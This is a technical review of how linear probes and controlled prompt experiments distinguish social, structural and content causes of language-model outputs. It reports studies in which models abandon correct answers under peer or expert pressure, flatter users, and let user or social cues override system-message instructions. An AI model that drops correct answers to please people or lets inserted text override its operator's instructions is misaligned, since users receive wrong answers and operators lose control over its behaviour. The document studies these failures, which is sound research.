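# Linear probes for telling social from structural causes of language model outputs, and what they can show about causation

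## Probes, activations and the two kinds of cause

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, usually to find out whether some point in the network's processing carries a particular piece of information. Researchers have recently begun using probes to tell apart the causes of a language model's output, which is harder. A model's answer often changes in response to social cues, such as a mention of a user's opinion or an expert's verdict. It also changes in response to structural cues, such as the order of the lines, the number of times a sentence appears, and the tag that marks a message as the developer's or the user's. A probe might classify these cues very well and still not show which of them caused a given answer.

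Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, supply a case where the difference matters. They gave models a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer. Then they inserted six lines, all asserting the same wrong option ("Person 1: The answer is B", "Person 2: The answer is B" and so on), and put the question again. Models that had been right often switched to B. This looks like conformity, meaning a change of answer toward one that the prompt attributes to peers or a group. But the inserted block contains six speakers, one sentence six times over, and a claim about the answer, and any of these could have produced the switch. (Most of the switching survived when Hu and Qu deleted the speakers.)

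Their models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the same behaviour in every frontier model in its tests. Conformity in those models depended heavily on how close the suggested answer was to the model's own. A group of ten often had no more effect than a group of five, so group size does not explain the conformity very well.

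Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

### How a probe is made

Virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current token and the ones before it, and adds that output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's activation at the final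 layer.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, shows the usual method from start to finish. Zeng began by assembling 120,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with two instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write at most four. In some prompts, one instruction was in the system message, which the developer writes, and the other was in the user's message. In the rest, both were in the user's message, and a social cue gave one of them more weight.

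Zeng let the model reply, then labelled each prompt by whether the reply obeyed the primary instruction, the secondary one, or neither. The labels could instead have recorded whether the prompt contained a CEO's order or a system message. This choice determines what a successful probe is evidence of, because a probe for the cue in the prompt and a probe for the model's behaviour support different claims even if they use the same activations.

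Zeng then stored the activation at the final token of the prompt, at every layer. A token's activation can depend only on text up to and including that token, so the final token's activation is the first that can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes the first word of its reply from that position. The model's weights stay frozen throughout.

Now the fitting. For two labels the probe is a logistic regression,

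p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p is the probe's estimate that the label is 1. Training picks the w and b that minimise cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the examples with label 1 and −log(1 − p) over those with label 0. A confident mistake therefore costs far more than a hesitant one. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With three labels, as in Zeng's case, the probe has one weight vector per label, and a softmax takes the place of the sigmoid.

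The last step is to test the probe on examples it did not see in training. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains on 70% of the items, tests on the other 30%, and averages over five random seeds. A score on the training examples alone means little, because an activation has so many dimensions that a probe can fit even random labels if the examples are few.

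There is a cheaper way to get a direction. Average the activations of all examples with label 1, do the same for label 0, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

This is the difference-of-means probe, which scores a new activation by w·h and, in the simplest version, puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. It needs no optimisation. Logistic regression fits w to separate the labels as well as possible, so its w can point in a quite different direction from the line between the averages. Zeng also computed a difference-of-means vector, using prompts with a majority cue and prompts with a system–user conflict.

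The linear representation hypothesis is a common explanation for why linear probes work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) writes it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. A probe then only has to pick out one term of the sum. Zhang and McCoy also show that a plain sum cannot encode a sequence, because the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum in any order. "The expert chose A and the user chose B" raises the same difficulty, since swapping the speakers leaves the list of concepts unchanged. Zhang and McCoy propose that models bind each item to a role before summing, and they derive working linear probes from that structure too. Binding matters for social cues because a probe can detect the concept "expert" without detecting what the expert said.

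### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If a model keeps its answer on 90 prompts out of 100, a probe that always predicts "kept" is 90% accurate even though it ignores the activations. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each label, so that probe scores 50%.

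AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

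The 0.5 baseline applies to the two-label case, though. Zeng uses three labels in unequal numbers and reports a micro-averaged AUROC, which pools the scores for all three labels before making the comparison. Suppose 90% of prompts carry one label and 5% carry each of the others. A probe that ignores the activation and returns those three percentages every time gets a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.925. We therefore need a separate baseline to judge whether a micro-averaged figure is high.

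### Social, structural and content drivers

The literature has no standard definition of "social" or "structural" causes, and authors often use the same word to mean different things.

A social driver is a cause that works through who, according to the prompt, asserts or wants something, such as a user, an authority or a majority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such cues in fairly pure form. In its prompts, an instruction comes from a CEO or an intern, from a paper in *Nature* or a personal blog, from most of the surveyed experts or a minority. Both sources appear in the same user message, so no role tag separates them.

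"Social" has a different meaning in "social sycophancy", which describes a model's reply, than in "social driver", which is a cause of the reply, whatever form the reply takes. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the facts support. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) explains that the social kind covers excessive praise, validation and acceptance of the user's framing, and that it need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgment.

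A structural driver is a cause that works through the prompt's arrangement, meaning its role tags, position, repetition, length and format. This covers two senses of "structural" that authors tend to use separately. One is the formal channel. *PromptPrism* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the structural level of a prompt as its roles (system, user, assistant, tools) and counts delimiters and position as "syntactic". *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same channel by putting one of two contradictory instructions in the system message. Six models from 2024 obeyed that instruction in only 9.6 to 45.8% of replies on average, so the formal channel is a weaker cause than its designers intended.

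Other authors use "structure" to mean layout or wording. Hu and Qu's "structural profile" of a line is its word count and the position of the answer in it. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), "prompt structure" includes grammatical mood, that is, whether the user makes a statement, asks a question or gives an order. Mood is hard to classify as social or structural because *Sweet Talkers* hypothesizes that a question or an order may exert a different social pressure from a statement, in which case a feature of the wording would convey social pressure.

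Real prompts combine social and structural causes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, observe that a system message differs from a user message in position, in chat role and in the label that identifies its source. Position and role are structural, while a label such as "Operator policy for this deployment" is social because it identifies the speaker. They put the same labelled line first in either the system (or developer) message or an ordinary user message, and set it against a later instruction. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, models followed the labelled line over the later instruction less often when it was in the system role than when it was in the user role. This held in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points. A plain comparison of "system" with "user" instructions would have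 mixed the effect of role with the effects of position and label.

Social and structural causes don't cover every case, because an assertion can also persuade as evidence. Someone unsure of a chemistry question who finds "the answer is B" in the margin of a textbook has some reason to consider B, even though nobody is pressing them. A content driver is a cause that works through what the prompt asserts, taken as evidence, regardless of who says it. Without this category, any answer switching that remained after the speakers were removed from the prompt would count as structural by default.

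Social psychologists draw a similar distinction between informational influence, where people follow others to be right, and normative influence, where they follow others to be accepted (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Models voted on which fruit to display in a room, a question with no correct answer, after being told that their peers preferred the other fruit. One sentence of the prompt made the ballot either named or secret. Four of six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was named. Nothing about the fruit had changed, so it is hard to attribute the difference to content.

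The psychologists' distinction differs slightly from the one between content and social drivers. In another condition, Bito and colleagues told the model that the peers had carefully seen the room. That is informational influence, but it is also a social driver because it works through who the speakers are. The same is true of the "authority" nudges in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026). The experiment uses expert endorsement as pressure that adds no task-specific evidence, but an expert's endorsement is some evidence to anyone who does not know the answer.

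### What it means for a cue to drive an output

To call a cue a driver is to make a counterfactual statement: without the cue, and with everything else the same, the output would have been different. Let c be 1 if the experimenter includes the cue and 0 if not, and let x be the rest of the prompt. The effect of the cue on switching is then

P(switch | c = 1, x) − P(switch | c = 0, x).

If the model always gives its most probable answer, as in Hu and Qu's experiment, each term is 0 or 1, and two runs are enough for a single prompt. Otherwise, the comparison requires repeated runs. Several recent datasets include this comparison. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) pairs every pressured prompt with a version that has the same question and evidence but no authority cue. *SyPS* (2026) measures the effects of cues such as validation-seeking and emotional pressure against a neutral prompt.

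Keeping everything else the same is the hard part. Deleting "Person 1:" from a line also shortens it by two words and moves the answer earlier. Hu and Qu avoided this by comparing "Person 1:" with "Expert 1:", which keeps the word count and the answer's position the same.

The six-line prompt also has several effects, one for each possible edit. Removing the names tests a social driver, cutting six copies to one tests repetition, and replacing the claim with neutral reminders ("Please review the question carefully") tests content. These effects can overlap. Hu and Qu suggest, as a working hypothesis, that models treat each repetition as fresh evidence, in which case repetition affects the output through content. The effects also don't have to add up. If either the names or the repetition alone would produce the switch, removing only one changes nothing, and each appears to have no effect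 when tested separately.

### Present, predictive, causal

All of this concerns the prompt and the output. A probe is trained on the model's activations between the two, and researchers use probes to support three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the label from activations. If the prompt contains the words "Person 1", the information is there from the start, and Alain and Bengio note that later layers cannot add any. The probe measures whether a layer holds the information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

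A stronger claim is that the information predicts the behaviour. Among prompts with the same six lines, the model might switch when the probe's score is high. That would be useful for monitoring, but the score and the switch could still have a common cause. For example, a hard question might leave the model uncertain, which could both raise the score and make a switch more likely, regardless of who was speaking.

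Attribution requires that the information cause the behaviour, meaning that the output depends on what the probe decodes. Researchers call this relation "use". Decoding alone cannot establish use, so researchers edit the activation and observe whether the output changes. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* calls decodability necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. It is right that decodability is not sufficient, but "necessary" is a little strong, since a model could use information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

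Combining a prompt experiment with a probe does not establish that the direction the probe found affected the output. Suppose adding the names raises the rate of switching, and a probe detects the names perfectly at layer 12. The names could still have raised the rate in some other way, such as by making the lines longer, while the probe's direction played no part. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats decodability and the effect of edits along a probe's direction as separate questions. It also cautions that if an edit fails the test, the evidence is insufficient under that setting, and the model may still use the information.

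## Prompt experiments that separate the speaker from the text

An experimenter can test whether a speaker matters by deleting the speaker from the prompt and asking the question again. This test does not require access to the model's activations, and researchers can check a probe against its result. If the model switches its answer about as often without the speakers, peer pressure does not explain most of the switching, regardless of what a probe detects.

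Conformity experiments usually keep the speakers in every condition. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, 15.6% of initially correct answers became wrong. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 62.9% did. Labelling one peer as a team leader or research director raised that figure only to 65.0%. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed their answers just 25.3% of the time, so a longer prompt with six people in it does not by itself explain the 62.9%. But that figure could still reflect either the agreement of six people or the wrong answer appearing six times.

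### Deleting the speaker

To separate the two explanations, Hu and Qu reused the questions from that experiment. The questions come from seven datasets covering school science, harder academic subjects, common misconceptions and four kinds of reasoning puzzle.

On each read of a question, before and after the inserted lines, they took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The lines asserted whichever wrong option had been most probable on the first read, and the second prompt also contained the model's first answer. Their main measure is the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong:

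HRR = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t),

where t is the right answer and a₀ and a₁ are the model's answers on the first and second read.

| Text before the second answer | Harmful revision | Difference from the speakerless lines, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check, nothing else | 10.3% | −56.2 |
| Assertions of an option that does not exist | 15.2% | −51.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | −46.8 |
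| "Person 1: The answer is B" and so on | 57.4% | −9.1 |
| "The answer is B", six times, no speaker | 66.5% | 0 |
| Named peers in conversational wording | 66.8% | +0.3 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | +12.9 |

The expert panel raises harmful revision by 69.1 points compared with the plain re-ask. The speakerless lines raise it by 56.2 points, about four fifths as much, to 66.5%, which Hu and Qu call the speaker-free floor. Compared with this floor, the panel raises the rate by 12.9 points and the bare "Person" label lowers it by 9.1, so on average mentioning ordinary people made the models less likely to switch than mentioning no speaker.

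The averages combine very different effects across models. The "Person" label raised harmful revision by 9.2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.5 in Gemma-2-9B, but lowered it by 30.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The expert panel raised harmful revision in all six models, by between 1.6 and 29.7 points. The largest increase was in Llama, from 68.6% to 98.3%, so the speaker matters a good deal in that model.

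The comparison changes the opening statement as well as the speaker. The speakerless block opens with a statement that the following text appeared before the final answer, while the "Person" block opens with a statement that other people have shared their answers. Hu and Qu tested the effect of the introduction separately for the experts, using questions on which the model's initial confidence was below 0.9. Adding only "Expert 1:" and so on to the speakerless lines raised harmful revision by 1.9 points, and introducing the speakers as a panel of professors added another 8.8, so most of the expert effect comes from that one introductory sentence.

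They also hid the answer options from two of the models, which then had to answer in their own words. Harmful revision was 75.4% with the speakerless lines, and the panel added only 2.1 points. The plain re-ask alone turned nearly half of the right answers wrong, and the speakerless figure was only 26.5 points higher. There is still a floor in this setting, but a large part of it is instability, so the panel's small addition is not clear evidence of a smaller social share.

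### What the text contributes

Deleting the speakers from the prompt leaves the claim, its repetition and its form. Exact wording matters little, because six paraphrases produced 65.9% harmful revision. Hu and Qu take the 15.2% for a nonexistent option as evidence that a model needs a real answer to move toward. This control may be weaker than it looks, because their method reads only the probabilities of the letters that the question offers. If they scored this condition in the same way, a model that copied the nonexistent option "E" would not be counted as having switched to it.

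Repetition does not explain the floor either, at least in the two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) in which Hu and Qu varied the number of lines. A single "The answer is B" produced 91.6% harmful revision, and six copies produced 74.7%. They suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering. That may be so, but the decline fits poorly with their working hypothesis that models treat each repetition as new evidence.

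With named speakers, the figures were 51.3% for one speaker and 62.7% for six. So one unattributed sentence moved these models much more than the same claim from one named speaker. Perhaps this is because "The answer is B" resembles a line from an answer key, while "Person 1: The answer is B" reads as one person's opinion.

The best evidence that the text works through its content comes from a test that changed only the description of the source. The two models saw six identical assertions, preceded by a clause that attributed them to a person, a database, an expert, a retrieved reference or an unrelated random string. Harmful revision rates were between 85.3% and 98.9% for the first four sources, 97.0% with no attribution and 52.0% for the random string. A model that merely copied the last answer in its prompt should copy just as often when the source is a random string, so much of the effect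 must depend on whether the text looks like evidence. Hu and Qu interpret the whole floor in roughly this way, which makes it largely a content driver in this report's terms.

A string unrelated to the question is not evidence, though, and 52.0% is still far above the 7.5% that a plain re-ask produced in the same models on the same datasets. Either the models gave the string too much weight as evidence, or the presence of a valid option in the prompt made them more likely to choose it regardless of its value as evidence. The second would be a structural cause, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

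Hu and Qu also asked the model to explain its answers, and had another language model classify the explanations. After switches in the speakerless condition, the model argued from the content of the question in 95.0% of its explanations and acknowledged reconsidering in only 1.4%. In a further 2.9%, it appealed to other people, although the prompt had not mentioned any.

### Answers that change without peers

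A model asked to reconsider may change its answer even if nobody has contradicted it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions separately. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 copy-question pairs. Each copy then answered again under separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer. In one condition it reconsidered alone, and in another it saw the other copies' answers without their reasoning.

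Alone, the copies changed 37.0% of their answers. With the peers' answers in view, they changed 46.8%. Subtracting gives an effect of 9.9 points, but this is a net figure, and the counts behind it are more interesting:

- 1,342 pairs changed in both conditions.
- 1,094 changed only when the copy saw its peers' answers.
- 581 changed only when the copy was alone.

Showing the peers coincided with a change in 21% of pairs and with no change in 11%. A difference between two averages can hide opposite effects of a cue on different prompts, and the 12.9-point difference for the expert panel could hide them too.

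Hao and colleagues prefer a stricter count that includes only pairs in which the answer stayed the same when the copy reconsidered alone but changed to a peer's answer when peers were in view. Of the 3,277 stable pairs, 960 (29.3%) met this standard. This means that more than half of the 2,436 changes that occurred with peers in view would also have occurred, in some form, without them.

Even the 29.3% probably includes some instability. On a different dataset, identical first-round calls gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, so one stable run does not guarantee another. The 29.3% also includes any effect the peers' answers would have had as unattributed text, since the experiment had no condition that showed the answers without a speaker.

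The baseline rate at which a model changes its answers without peers varies with the prompt and the model. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. Across models, the baseline ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates come from questions on which copies of the model had already disagreed, so they would be lower on ordinary questions. Still, a study of conformity needs its own no-peer condition, with the same model and the same request to reconsider.

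### Pressure without a right answer

When a model agrees with its peers on a factual question, the content of their answers could always be the reason, because the peers might be right. Bito and colleagues avoid this problem by having models vote between two fruits, by named or secret ballot. They ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them.

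They then added other kinds of pressure to the named ballot. Five of the six models sided with their peers more often when the prompt stated that the vote would count in the model's performance review than when it stated that the vote would not. GPT-5.1 had hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Four models also conformed more when told that the peers were regular teammates. Llama-3.1-70B already followed its peers every time under the named ballot, so its conformity could not increase, and Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of these cues.

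Bito and colleagues also gave one speaker a record of past meetings in which others had backed that speaker's proposals. Four models followed this speaker more than they followed a speaker with no such record. In another variant, a new speaker wore the same colour of shirt as the influential one. Three models conformed more to the new speaker, one conformed less, and two did not conform at all, so this is weak evidence that shirt colour affects conformity.

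The ballot and review results are good evidence of a social driver that does not depend on learning anything about the fruit. It is less clear what sort of social driver it is, because two explanations would produce the same votes. A sentence about a performance review could matter because agreement tends to follow such sentences in human writing, or because it hints that the experimenter expects the model to be agreeable, in which case it works much like an instruction.

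In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead compared models with an ideal reasoner. They gave nine models a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisors in a medical, legal or investment case, and stated how accurate each source was. For an ideal reasoner, a source that is right with probability q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the log-odds of the option it supports, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The researchers estimated the weight the models gave each source, with 1 matching the ideal reasoner. They interpret a weight above 1 on the advisors as a sign of normative influence.

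In the legal case, q was 0.55, so each source should have shifted the log-odds by only 0.20. If three advisors contradict the private clue, the correct log-odds are 3 × 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.40, which gives the advisors' option a probability of 60%. The estimated weights were 0.81 for the clue and above 1.55 for advisors. If these weights multiply the log-odds, the total is at least 0.77, which gives a probability of at least 68%. In the other two cases, the models gave too little weight to every source.

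This identifies the social share as the excess over what the evidence warrants when the evidence is poor. The inference has two weaknesses. Only the legal case had sources this unreliable, so the legal setting could explain the excess. Also, even without any pull toward approval, a model can give too much weight to three sentences that support an option, as the speaker-free floor shows.

### Status as a fact and as an instruction

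A prompt can give information about a speaker through a label such as "expert", or it can state whose view should prevail. Barkett (2026) tested both kinds of prompt in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University. Two model instances rated the sentiment of the same film review, received each other's ratings and could then revise their own. Barkett measured deference as how often each instance moved its rating toward the other's.

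In a pilot, the prompts described the partners' credentials and expertise. The two instances deferred at rates that differed by 6 points, which could easily be chance (p = .23). The prompts in the full experiment called one instance a senior expert and team leader whose judgment takes precedence, and the other a junior trainee. The junior instance of GPT-4.1-nano deferred in 59.2% of trials and the senior one in 24.1%, a difference of 35 points. When the two instances had equal status, they deferred in 44.1% and 42.5% of trials.

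Barkett concludes that models respond more to procedural instructions than to social signals. The results support this for one small model, though the credentials and the explicit roles were tested in separate experiments. The conclusion matters for classifying a driver as social or structural, because "your partner's judgment takes precedence" mentions a person but also states what to do. A model that follows this instruction may be responding only to the prompt's author and not to the partner.

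The thesis also pairs GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78% of trials whatever its rank, and Barkett takes this as evidence that capability dominates status. This interpretation is less convincing, because GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its weaker partner just as often, in 75.7% of trials, when the two had equal status. A simpler possibility is that two different models start with different ratings more often than two copies do, which gives both more opportunities to change their ratings. Rank still mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, whose deference fell to 37.1% when the prompt made it the senior partner.

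### Moving an instruction without changing its words

Structural causes are easier to isolate, because an experimenter can move a line without changing its wording. Laddha and colleagues did this with 1,080 small tasks, each with up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. For example, one line might ask for field names in camelCase and another for kebab-case, and a program checks which style the reply uses. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning on and off, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

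In one test, a user's instruction conflicted with a saved memory note. When both were in the same message, models followed the first one 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When each had its own message, they followed the first one only 23 to 63% of the time. The drop was at least 20 percentage points for every model. Each source came first equally often, so the source's identity cannot explain the drop. This is one of the purest structural effects in the literature, and comparing "user" with "memory" in a fixed order would have made it look like a preference between sources.

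Role is harder to isolate than position. Laddha and colleagues found that the system role makes a policy less likely to win in tasks with tools and file writing, but they point out a confound. The chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system (or developer) message, so a policy in the system role is next to those definitions. None of the models showed the drop in formatting tasks, which involve no tools. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from the role itself.

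The effect of role also depends on position and on the model. In the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, a developer message that came last won about 88% of conflicts, while the same labelled text in a user message won 54 to 63%. When the developer message came first, it still won 63% and 76% of conflicts in the two gpt-oss models, compared with 6 to 17% for the corresponding system message in the Qwen 3 models. The effect of the system role therefore can't be given as a single number, and a probe trained on one arrangement of messages may be detecting that arrangement rather than the role.

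### Newer models and the size of the social share

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* covers six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose among four words, first alone and then after a list of answers from one to ten participants, who all gave the same less favoured word. Repeating each question 100 times lets researchers compare whole distributions of answers.

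When ten participants suggested a word, its share rose by an average of 49 points if the model had often produced the word itself. The share rose by 30 points for a near-synonym the model had never produced, 24 for a word with a partly similar meaning, and 0 for a word with a very different meaning. For example, one sentence describes how a student still feels about trigonometry problems after weeks of study. With no participants, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread". It chose "anxiety" 22 times out of 100 after one participant had done so, 96 times after five, and 68 times after ten. It never chose "excitement", however many participants had chosen it.

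These results suggest that the models do not just copy the most repeated word, since "excitement" appeared as often as "anxiety" did. But a zero here does not prove that the cue had no effect. If a consensus always added 3 to the log-odds of the suggested word, a word with a probability of 50% would go to 95%, while a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would go to about 20 in 10,000, and 100 trials would usually show no change. Hu and Qu's small models shifted much more. On questions where a model was more than 99% confident of the right answer, the speakerless lines still produced harmful revision in 52 to 70% of cases, and each of those switches requires a log-odds shift of at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

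In the frontier experiment, moving toward a word the model already uses counts as informational, and moving toward a new word counts as closer to normative. The fruit vote instead varied the pressure itself. A new word that is a near-synonym of "dread" is also a reasonable answer, so a model could adopt it for informational reasons. The prompts also always include the participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 49 points would remain if the same text were unattributed.

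So the estimates disagree partly because the researchers subtract different baselines. Hao and colleagues subtract changes that occur without peers, and Bito and colleagues subtract conformity under a secret ballot. Only Hu and Qu subtract the effect of the claim's text, and their social remainder is by far the smallest relative to the total. Even that remainder depends on the comparison used. Replacing "Person" with an expert panel raises harmful revision by 22.0 points, while adding the panel to text with no speaker raises it by 12.9.

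For factual questions and small models, the claim itself seems to account for most of the effect, and the speaker makes that effect stronger or weaker. This conclusion does not extend to every output. The fruit vote involves no facts that a claim could supply, yet some models changed sides because of one sentence about who would see their vote. Nobody has yet published the comparison without a speaker for frontier models, and model size is a poor guide to what it would find. Among the Qwen models Hu and Qu tested, larger ones were more susceptible, but the pattern did not hold across model families.

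### From the prompt to the route inside

All of these designs estimate the causal effect of changing a prompt, but they do not identify the process inside the model by which that change alters the answer.

The six speakerless lines might raise one model's confidence that B is correct, while another model might keep its original estimate of the answer but output B through a separate copying process. Calling the lines a random string could then reduce switching in the first model by lowering its confidence in B, and in the second by suppressing the copying. Both models would show the same harmful revision rates.

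Deleting a name also does not remove every implied speaker. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" to describe the prompt, and accept that a model may still treat the text as evidence. A model could also represent an unattributed "The answer is B" as coming from the user or from whoever set the test. Part of the speaker-free floor would then be due to an implied speaker, and counting switched answers could not reveal this.

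## Studies that decode social and structural cues from activations

If a model represents an unattributed line as coming from the user, that representation must be somewhere in its activations, and a probe might find it. The probe's training labels determine what its success would mean. A label can record a cue in the prompt (a CEO's order), the model's behaviour (a reply that obeys the order), or a cause (the reply obeys because a CEO gave the order). Researchers can observe the cue and the behaviour directly, but someone has to judge the cause or estimate it from further runs.

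Neither a cue probe nor a behaviour probe can establish that the cue caused the behaviour. A probe trained on causes would come closest to telling social from structural drivers, but it can only be as good as the judgments behind it. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, show how shaky these can be. They had Claude Opus 4.5 sort sentences from other models' reasoning into six ways of giving in to a user. The instructions told Claude that every sentence committed the model to an incorrect suggestion, and offered no category for sentences that did not. One of the sentences filed under "Confused Capitulation" was "Maybe I should double-check the solubility of sugar and salt." (Their probes use better labels, which come from repeated runs.)

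### Obeying the system message and obeying the majority

Zeng's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closest to using probes to compare social and structural drivers directly. The prompts paired a primary instruction with a secondary one that conflicted with it over the reply's language, its word count, its sentence count, or the use or frequency of a keyword. In one set of prompts, the primary instruction came from the system message. In the other three sets, it came from a CEO rather than an intern, from *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or from a majority rather than a minority. The labels record whether the model obeyed the primary instruction, the secondary one, or neither.

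Zeng trained separate probes for each of the four sets. The probes' micro-averaged AUROC rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 of 32, and exceeded 0.89 in every set. AUROC rose earlier and higher for system–user conflicts than for social conflicts. Zeng concludes that the model quickly forms an internal representation of its decision to obey.

The micro-averaged AUROC of 0.89 is hard to interpret because even a probe that ignores the activations can score high when the labels are unevenly distributed. The study includes no such baseline, since its only control is a random steering vector. The higher score for system–user conflicts could even come from more uneven labels. The rise in scores through the layers is better evidence that the probes detect something, because a constant guess would score the same at every layer.

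However, the probes may be detecting something other than a decision about authority. Geng and colleagues, whose prompts Zeng extended, had found that models have biases that don't depend on the source of a request, such as a bias towards longer replies. If Llama tends to write at least ten sentences whichever source asks for them, a probe could predict the label from which source asked for the longer reply, without any information about how the model weighs the two sources. Testing the probe on a type of constraint absent from its training data would help rule this out, but Zeng does not report such a test.

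### What a cosine near zero can show

Zeng then compared the directions of the probes' weight vectors at layer 12. The cosine of two vectors w and v is

cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the "primary" and "secondary" labels, the cosines between the system–user probe and each social probe were near zero or slightly negative, while the three social probes resembled one another. The grouping was much weaker for the "neither" label. Zeng infers that the model represents system–user conflicts and social conflicts in distinct subspaces, and uses this to explain why it obeys social cues more.

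The system–user and social prompts also differ in layout. System–user prompts split the two instructions between two messages, while all the social prompts put both in the user's message and introduce each with a description of its source. The three social probes might therefore resemble one another because their prompts share a layout. A crossed design, with the CEO's order sometimes in the system message and sometimes in the user's, would help test this.

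Two probes can detect the same signal with perpendicular weights, even when the signal is in the same coordinate of the activation. Suppose a signal s determines the reply and is always in the first coordinate, added to noise n. In one set of prompts the activation is (s + n, n), so the best weights are (1, −1), which cancel the noise. In another set it is (s + n, −n), so the best weights are (1, 1). The cosine between the two probes is zero, but both recover s.

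Near-zero cosines are also common by default. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. If many directions predict the label about equally well, two probes trained on different halves of the same prompts may also have a cosine near zero. The similarity of the social probes to each other suggests that their weights are not arbitrary, but Zeng doesn't report the similarity between two system–user probes, which is needed to judge the separation.

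In pipelines of several language models, Kumarappan and Mujoo (*Not Just RLHF*) trace wrong answers to a shared circuit in layers 14 to 18, which combines the strength of a consensus with the framing of the channel that delivers it. This suggests that a social and a structural cue can feed into the same computation. If so, separate directions for the cues would not mean separate causes of the answer. The finding doesn't directly contradict Zeng, since one circuit can use several directions.

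### Which instruction pushes the first word

Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed directly to the first token of the reply. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so its output can be split into one part per earlier token. Zeng projected each part onto the output vector of the predicted token, then summed the results for each instruction over its words and over all heads and layers. If C₁ and C₂ are the totals for the primary and secondary instructions, the primary instruction's share is C₁/(C₁ + C₂). Zeng counted shares of opposite sign as a detected conflict.

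| Share of prompts | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Primary instruction has at least as large a share | 6.52% | 71.01% |
| The two shares have opposite signs | 25.61% | 16.42% |
| Primary share is the positive one, among opposite signs | 10.92% | 71.74% |

(Zeng's caption gives the last row as a percentage of all prompts, but it cannot be that for the majority condition, where it is larger than the row above.)

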